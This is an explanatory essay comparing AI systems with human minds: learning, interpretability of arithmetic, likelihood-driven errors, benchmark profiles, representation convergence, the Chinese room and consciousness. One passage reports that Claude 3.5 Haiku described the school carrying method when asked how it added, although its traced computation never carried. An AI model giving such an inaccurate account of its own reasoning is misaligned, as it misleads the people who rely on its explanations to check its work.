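Abbate's criticism challenges the claim that machines will match experts, but it doesn't affect the argument that they can do so without copying them. Daniel Susskind, for example, tells economists to assume that AI will take over more and more tasks "gradually, but relentlessly". But progress depends partly on what people choose to build and record. Mathematicians spent years translating their subject into Lean before AI could use it to check advanced proofs. Hospitals could give developers a much better way to train and test medical AI by recording the eventual outcome of every diagnosis and sharing the data, but they could also decide not to share it.

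## How do today's systems differ from human minds?

A machine can match an expert without thinking like one, but that doesn't tell us how much today's systems differ from people. They train on far more text than anyone could read, and they make some mistakes that a careful ten-year-old wouldn't. But researchers have also found concepts and even steps of reasoning inside them that resemble human ones.

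### Learning

By the age of 13, a child in a talkative home has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child has heard.

These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. Children also learn by looking, touching and making mistakes, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Llama 3 learned dozens of languages and a good deal of medicine and law from its text, which no child does. In BabyLM, a research contest held since 2023, models train on no more than 100 million words, and the best entries learn much of English grammar. So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar, though it seems to need them for expert knowledge.

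A clearer difference is that people keep learning from their mistakes after training. A junior doctor who misses a fracture on Monday will probably look harder on Tuesday. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed once its developer releases it. If a user points out a mistake, the model can still take account of it for the rest of the conversation.

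Developers compensate for models' lack of long-term memory by saving notes or past conversations and adding them to the model's input. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "capability contortion", because it uses a strong short-term memory to hide the lack of a long-term one. The paper argues that this approach takes a lot of computing power and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

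A model could instead keep training as it works, but new training tends to overwrite old skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of dealing with this on a small model with 8 billion weights. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged, produced a large gain on finance but lost almost all of it during the biology stage. The only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects trained each new version of the model to stay close to the previous version's answers.

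Systems need to replace outdated knowledge as well as retain what they have learned. When the researchers introduced facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, the methods that were best at keeping knowledge had trouble replacing it. Reinforcement learning handled the new facts best, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. People also hold on to outdated facts, but studying one subject, such as biology, doesn't usually make them forget another, such as finance.

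Two results from November 2026 suggest that models could help to solve this themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of its 27 billion weights, raising its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the other, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. That's plausible, but in the first experiment every session started from the original weights, so the gains never built on each other as a professional's do over a career.

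### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence of how a model reaches its answers. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built a more readable copy of it out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They traced which features fed into which, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

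When the model adds 36 and 59, two calculations run side by side:

1. One set of features responds to the rough size of the numbers. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92".
2. Another set responds only to the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "ends in 5".
3. Later features combine the two results. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92.

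The rough sum doesn't need to be very accurate. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so if the rough sum is off by less than five, the nearest number with the correct last digit is the right answer. Here the rough sum was off by three.

At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The traced calculation never carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned the explanation from the many descriptions of the school method in its training text.

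This is good evidence of a different process, though the difference is smaller than it first looks. People also know the sums of single digits by heart, and many estimate. They are often wrong about their own reasoning too. In an experiment that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Almost four times as many picked the pair on the far right as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason.

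Other results in the same study make the model look more like a person. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento, so it must have been using the state as a middle step. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and they influenced how the line led up to that word.

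In the example most relevant to the professions, the researchers described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the question never mentioned it, and the model suggested asking about her vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about her appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor would also move from symptoms to a likely disease and then to a question that could confirm it.

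Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they try, and they published the successes. The model's processing in the other three-quarters could be stranger, or just harder to trace. Current models are also much larger, and they usually write out their reasoning before answering, which could lead them to use the method taught in school after all.

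This written reasoning can look more human than it is. Models sometimes appear to stop, realise something and change course, but such changes are rare, according to *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made them in under 2% of its attempts at one set of word puzzles, and answers were usually less accurate when a change had occurred. In people, sudden insights tend to be right more often than solutions worked out step by step.

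### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted some of language models' odd mistakes from their training. A model that learned by predicting text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

GPT-4 was tested on simple ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. It decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 also put a list of words into reverse order correctly 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

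A system's accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2. A person working on paper would find both calculations equally easy.

Training models to reason reduced these errors without removing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which did so well on the written medical cases. It handled rare versions of a task almost as well as common ones, unless the researchers made the task harder. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was improbable, which suggests those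 cases were harder for it.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) suggests one reason. When the hidden message consisted of nonsense words, two other reasoning models kept treating their correct working as possibly wrong because the result "does not make sense in English".

Like the models, people can let what sounds right interfere with tasks where it shouldn't count. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. The students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions, but only 10% of those that had unbelievable ones. The affected tasks differ, however, since someone who has understood a cipher can decode nonsense letter by letter about as accurately as English.

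These particular errors may matter little now, since an agent can write a short program to decode a cipher. The underlying tendency would matter more in professional work, for instance if a contract contained an unusual clause that closely resembled a standard one. None of these experiments tested the models of late 2026.

### An uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues devised the test that put GPT-5 at 57% of a well-educated adult's level. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the researchers chose ten of these and scored each out of ten points.

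| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Recalling knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

No healthy adult has a profile like GPT-5's. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do fairly well on the others, and someone with full marks in mathematics and none in forming memories would have a neurological disorder. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything it learned at work.

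The scale also understates how uneven the models are, because it stops at ten. GPT-5 got full marks for school and early university mathematics, and OpenAI reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Without that limit, the gap between mathematics and memory would be far larger.

Some of the low scores have probably risen since 2025, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast that can happen. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around simple, abstract computer games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The test was supposed to capture people's advantage over machines in learning an unfamiliar task from a little experience.

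In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The best score in ARC Prize's *Results* was still 7.78% in early July, but Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.16% later that month. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Smaller models remain far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

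The best models also learn these games from less experience than people do. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play and recorded how many actions they needed. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Machines still need far more examples than people do in their initial training, but once trained, they no longer always need far more to learn a single task.

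Astra's way of playing was less familiar. It reduced each game to an algebra-like shorthand it made up, recording where things were and which moves to make in what order. Its success also depended heavily on memory. The human players had no notepad, while Astra could write notes and carry them forward. In the standard set-up, where it kept only those notes, its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

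ARC Prize doesn't regard this as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Developers can also practise on the public games, which may explain part of the jump.

As of July 2026, AI models were still weak at simple visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models 85 visual puzzles, such as following a tangled rope to its far end or counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people got 96.1% right on average. GPT-5.5 got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got only 3.5%, even though it led most reasoning and coding rankings at the time. Agents that could write their own image-analysis programs got between 24.7% and 50.6%.

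No short description captures the path of a tangled rope, so these puzzles can't be solved by looking once and then working from a description. People keep looking back at the picture, but the models often seemed to guess where the rope ended from where it started, or to judge two shapes by what such shapes are usually like without comparing them. These errors resemble the cipher errors, in which the models also gave a likely answer instead of the one the input supported.

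The 85-point gap may not reflect a basic difference between models and people, since the gap on ARC-AGI-3 also looked like one until September. Zhang and colleagues tested no model from the GPT-6 generation. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), an October test in which models controlled a simulated robot arm, provides some newer evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did well at placing objects, but tasks that needed precise positioning or several steps remained hard, and more reasoning didn't always help.

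### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to show that a language model can be like a person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing language model on records of psychology experiments. A typical record describes a choice, such as between two slot machines with unknown odds, and lists what the person picked each time. The version that *Nature* published, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), used more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

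Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, and in nearly every experiment it beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for that task. It also seemed to have learned something specific to people, because in a set of economic games it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time, but only 35% of the time for artificial players whose overall statistics matched the humans'.

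O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that many psychologists were unconvinced that the model, Centaur, worked like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat 256 digits from memory, while people manage about seven. A later study, which Live Science covered, suggests that Centaur had partly memorised patterns in the answers. When the researchers replaced a task's description with an instruction to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers people had given in the original experiment.

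*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people choose, and that the same training could fit it to almost any behaviour, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar behaviour alone can't show that a system is human-like, because two systems can perform the same function with entirely different internal workings.

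A machine can give the same answers as a person without reaching them the same way. Suppose one person adds 36 and 59 by carrying, a second adds 36 and 60 and takes away 1, and a computer looks the sum up in a table of 10,000 answers. All three get 95, and they will agree on every other pair of two-digit numbers. The table would therefore predict the first person's answers perfectly, even though the computer never carries. A researcher would need other evidence to tell the methods apart. Unlike the computer, the person who carries should be slower on 36 + 59 than on 31 + 52, which needs no carrying, and should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten after forgetting the 1.

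In an example from Centaur's creators, people in an experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. The researchers used Centaur's successes to find where a simpler model was going wrong, and arrived at a rule that takes a weighted average of counting the positive ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. The rule predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did. A network with billions of weights and a one-sentence rule can't both be the way people choose, so equal accuracy doesn't settle which is closer to what people do. Centaur's main value may be as a guide to better theories, as it was here.

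### Similar concepts and brain activity

Stronger evidence of likeness comes from how models represent objects. In 2025 Changde Du of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and colleagues gave models sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. The choice is easy for a hammer, a saw and a banana, but for a hammer, a saw and a guitar it depends on what the chooser thinks matters. From 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects, the researchers identified 66 dimensions that explained the models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions that earlier researchers had found in people.

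Nobody had told the models to use these categories, but some resemblance was to be expected because they had learned from text and pictures that people made, in which hammers appear near saws. The result shows that models and people sort objects into similar groups, but not whether they use the same process to do it.

Researchers have also compared models directly with the brain. They record brain activity while people read sentences, give the same sentences to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the recorded activity from the model's internal numbers. They then test the formula on new sentences. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf of MIT and colleagues found that the best of 43 models predicted almost all the predictable variation in brain activity. Centaur's internal activity also moved closer to human brain activity after it was trained on psychology experiments, according to *A foundation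 model to predict and capture human cognition*.

These scores are easy to inflate. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. The usual method put sentences from the same passage in both the data for fitting the formula and the data for testing it. Brain activity drifts slowly, so recordings made close together look alike whatever the person is reading. A simple measure of closeness in time, with no information about language, predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Sentence length and position explained why even untrained models had scored surprisingly well. Some real similarity may remain, but it is smaller than the early figures implied.

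### Which differences are well supported

The evidence that machines learn differently from humans is very strong. Nobody disputes that language models learn from far more text than people do, or that a released model's weights stay fixed. Research on lasting learning could let models keep learning after release, but no system yet improves over months of work as a trainee does.

The claim that AI systems have uneven abilities is nearly as well supported, but their current weaknesses may not be permanent. Humans appeared to do better than machines on ARC-AGI-3, but about five months later machines did better. It is therefore safer to expect some surprising weaknesses at any given time than to predict that a particular one will last. Researchers have clearly shown that a bias toward likely wording distorted the answers of models up to 2024, but not how much of that bias remains in newer models.

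Whether machines reach their answers by a different process is much less settled, and the answer probably varies by task. Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers using a method that schools don't teach, but it inferred a disease from symptoms and used that to choose a question, much as a doctor would. The Susskinds' description of machines that work nothing like professionals fits Deep Blue better than it fits a language model, which learned from professionals' own writing. Similar concepts and brain scores are some evidence of likeness, but none of this work shows that a model thinks as people do. It also doesn't address the separate dispute about whether machines understand or experience anything.

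## Will more capable machines become more like us?

Future systems could become more like people in some respects and less like them in others. A model that remembered its mistakes for years would learn more like a human trainee, even if it reached its answers by steps no person would use. The forecast that machines won't think like human professionals therefore contains several predictions, some much easier to test than others.

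### The space of possible minds

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the British computer scientist Aaron Sloman argued that no single boundary separates things with minds from things without. He also didn't think minds formed a single scale from simple to human, and expected "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Ball, 2022). He wanted researchers to map the space of possible minds by working out what different animals and machines can and can't do. If he was right, a machine can become far more capable without becoming more human, because it could improve in many other directions.

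In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) divides minds into three layers. The reactive layer responds automatically to events, the deliberative layer considers possible futures and makes plans, and the third layer monitors and redirects the other two. If insects have only the reactive layer, a flea's awareness is very different from a chimpanzee's. A machine could likewise share some human mental abilities and completely lack others.

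Different hardware alone is a weak reason to expect machines to stay unlike us because, as Sloman points out, the same software can run on very different physical machines. Differences in bodies and histories matter more. A person has one body and one past, and can't undo a conversation. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, notes that a user can rewind a chat with a language model and get a different continuation. He also notes that the model simulates a range of possible characters instead of a single fixed one. He describes its behaviour as very human-like on the surface but "radically exotic" underneath.

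In a 2016 essay, Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London mapped possible minds by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. People are high on both axes and a brick is low on both. The map has room for "conscious exotica", which have experiences but are very unlike people, and for machines that behave like people but experience nothing. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) adds that an AI might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer.

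### How training by score could increase the difference

Reinforcement learning could move models further from human methods. For example, a model might use a textbook method in 99% of its attempts at a problem and a strange shortcut in the other 1%. The textbook method works half the time and the shortcut 90% of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the odds of using the shortcut grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per round. They start at 1 to 99, so the shortcut becomes the more common method after eight rounds and accounts for over 90% of attempts after twelve.

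In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning mixed languages in its written reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell slightly.

Developers can keep a model closer to human habits, but they may have to give up some performance. Human graders also make models work more like people if they prefer work that looks familiar. Training can strengthen only methods that the model tries, most of which it first learned from human text. Models probably move away from human methods fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result and nobody needs to follow the method.

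### Why models might converge

The main argument for convergence is that people and machines have to deal with the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input, such as a photograph. If two networks each give similar lists to a cat and a dog but a very different list to a lorry, their representations are alike in that respect.

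Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A program that only has to tell cats from dogs might need only the shape of the ears, but one that must also judge an animal's age and predict its movements needs to capture much more about it. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to arrive at simple solutions.

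"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the most capable ones represented pictures more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. It also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model, then counted the matches. Better language models matched more often, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. With about 1,000 pictures, chance alone would give about 0.01.

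The agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more pictures. For one pair, a vision model and a language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model could now find another car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still agreed fairly well, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models had mostly stopped becoming more like the vision model as their reasoning improved.

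Some of the apparent convergence also came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by randomly shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. Most of the overall convergence then disappeared, though items still had similar close neighbours across models. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the links connecting the whole collection are also similar across models, but the distances are much less similar, as if two maps showed the same roads between towns but gave different lengths for them.

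Models could agree perfectly with one another and still not be like humans. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that some representations resemble ours, such as models trained only on text arranging colours roughly as people perceive them. But they also warn that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make AI human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They expect convergence only in systems that do many tasks, so a program that only reads breast scans might rely on shortcuts that no radiologist uses.

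Two systems can also share a representation without sharing a method. Deep Blue and Kasparov both had to keep track of the same pieces, but they chose their moves very differently.

Training on human language has similar limits. It gives models our concepts, our explanations and many of our prejudices, but not the skills that people can't put into words. A model can also learn to describe a human method without using it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the human method of addition but added numbers in a different way.

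### What developers could add

Some differences may shrink because developers are trying to remove them. Companies want AI that remembers clients, learns on the job, predicts the results of its actions and handles physical objects. The table shows how much more human-like each change would make a machine.

| Addition | What would become more human-like | What could stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Knowing a client's history and its own past mistakes | Users could copy, edit or delete its memories |
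| Continual learning | Improving through practice at work | Thousands of copies could pool what they learn |
| World models, which predict how a situation will change | Imagining consequences before acting | The predictions might come from an unfamiliar method |
| A robot body | Learning from touch and movement | It would have no childhood, hunger or ageing |

In his 2024 paper, Shanahan argues that changes like these could gradually justify describing machines in more human terms. It is more reasonable to say that a model has beliefs if it can check its statements against the outside world. A long life and a lasting memory might make it reasonable to speak of a self. Robot bodies will probably take longer. Huh and colleagues note that robots are often expensive and slow, which limits the data they can provide.

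Developers have little reason to copy every human trait, however. A hospital would pay for a system that remembers patients, but not for one that gets tired. Commercial pressure should therefore make machines more human-like only where that helps with the work.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave exactly as if it understood language without understanding anything. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The answers are so good that the people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese.

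Searle argues that following the right program can't be enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he does what a computer does, manipulating symbols by their shapes, and never learns what they mean.

Functionalists, who think mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that a whole brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents say that his brain would then be running two systems, and that the one answering in Chinese might know the way to a restaurant in Beijing even if Searle, asked in English, had no idea.

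Intuition can't settle the dispute over Searle's Chinese room, because the rulebook would have to be unimaginably large and fast to use. The stronger part of Searle's argument is that symbols alone don't connect to anything. Sloman partly agrees, since he thinks that what a symbol refers to depends partly on the system's links to its surroundings. A program that can use a camera to find a restaurant more plausibly understands the word "restaurant" than one that only moves characters around. Searle, however, thought a camera would only supply more symbols.

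### General intelligence that isn't human

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards". In their view, intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, cover every task or be human-like. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, reports that they compare people with octopuses, which can control eight arms independently. People can't, but nobody thinks that makes them unintelligent.

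The comment only partly supports the idea that machines will remain unlike us. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the comment's claim that thinking machines have arrived in a form "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined".

The four researchers also say that we judge other people's intelligence only from what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that a giant table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that we can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence in people because we already know that they work roughly as we do.

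Such a table is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible messages of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says language models show that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that big. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. A model with far fewer numbers than there are possible messages has to reuse what it has learned, and this is some evidence of intelligence.

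In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes the more practical objection that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence. That matters for the prediction that machines will outperform professionals, but much less for the prediction that they won't think like them, because a machine could be unlike people whether or not it is generally intelligent.

### The dispute about consciousness

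Many functionalists think that carrying out the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Some argue for this by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would keep behaving as before, and would still say that coffee tastes bitter. It would be strange if experience disappeared somewhere along the way without affecting anything the person said. If it didn't disappear, the organisation of the brain must matter more than its material.

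In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. He describes intelligence as mainly about doing things and consciousness as mainly about being. He rejects the argument that a brain would stay conscious if chips replaced its neurons, because he thinks no chip could replace a neuron perfectly. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire in order to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a true replacement would need a metabolism too.

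A functionalist could reply that the chip only has to fire at the right moments, and that it could calculate how much waste would have built up. Seth would presumably answer that calculating waste isn't the same as producing it. They mainly disagree about whether consciousness depends on a living cell keeping itself going. If only a neuron's effects on other neurons matter, the chip is good enough.

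Seth also points out that an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, while a living thing has to keep working or it decays. This difference is real, but it doesn't follow that experience depends on it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts functionalism, which says the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, with Seth's view that properties of living things may be necessary. Even if functionalism is false, life may not be necessary. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a digital machine might still be conscious if its hardware had the right physical structure. A possible middle ground, suggested in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), is to use biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter.

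A model's own reports can't settle whether it has feelings. Its training data contains many human descriptions of pain and pleasure, so it could describe them convincingly without feeling either. A developer could also train it to deny having feelings, and the denial would be just as uninformative. Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* predicts that people will build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute before anyone knows the answer.

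### When a reviewer expects human mistakes

How machines differ from people already matters to anyone who checks their work. In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, Granger observes that tests for job applicants leave out many abilities, such as avoiding bizarre errors, because employers assume everyone has them. One of his examples is a partly self-driving car that drove into the side of a truck, apparently because the truck looked like the sky. The technology is now old, but his point still applies because nobody can list all such errors in advance.

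A senior lawyer might review a summary of a lease that requires 18 months' notice to leave, although six is normal. A trainee writing the summary would probably copy the 18 correctly but might struggle with the complicated formula for raising the rent. An AI system might explain the formula perfectly but write "six months" because that is what leases usually require. The lawyer might then see that the formula is correct and assume the easy parts are right too.

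Errors like this can get through even if the machine makes fewer of them. Suppose trainees make a serious mistake in 100 of every 1,000 summaries, and 80 of those 100 also look careless. A lawyer who carefully checks every summary that looks careless will miss only 20 of the bad ones. If the machine makes serious mistakes in 50 summaries but all 50 look polished, the same lawyer will miss them all, so two and a half times as many bad summaries will reach the client even though the machine produced half as many.

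The lawyer could instead check every date and number against the lease, even those that look simple. The firm could also plant a few errors of this kind and count how many the reviewers find.

Machines can also be more useful when they make different mistakes from people. If a lawyer and a machine each miss 10% of the problems in a contract and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they always miss the same problems, the second check adds nothing. A firm that uses AI as an independent checker therefore has a reason to keep it unlike its lawyers.

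### What could prove the second half wrong

Patterns of error are the easiest kind of likeness to test. Researchers would give professionals and machines the same new cases and see whether they got the same ones wrong. If a doctor and a model each get 80% right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If this happens in 84% of cases, a common measure of agreement beyond chance is

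(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The number is hard to interpret without the same measurement for pairs of doctors. If pairs of doctors also score about 0.5, the model makes mistakes much as a doctor does. If they score 0.5 and the model scores 0.1 with each of them, its mistakes are different. Researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models, using harder cases as the models improve, because a system that makes almost no errors leaves too few to compare.

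Learning is also fairly easy to test. An employer could give a trainee and an AI system the same job and the same corrections for six months, then compare how much each improved and what each forgot.

It is harder to test whether machines and people use the same process. Researchers would have to trace a model's method on a professional task, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition, and compare it with evidence of how people do that task. Brain recordings may help. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) and *The Platonic Brain* (2026) both infer from the convergence hypothesis that more capable models should match brain activity more closely. If the match improved steadily with capability, that would support convergence, provided researchers ruled out the flaws that inflated earlier scores.

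The forecast also needs a threshold for failure, because a determined defender could always find some remaining difference between machines and professionals. It would be reasonable to say it has failed if machines and professionals make the same errors about as often as two professionals do, and if machines learn from a similar amount of practice and use recognisably similar methods on most tasks. Someone should settle the details before the results come in.

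No such test exists for experience. Seth and his opponents could agree completely on what a machine does and how it works, and still disagree about whether it feels anything.
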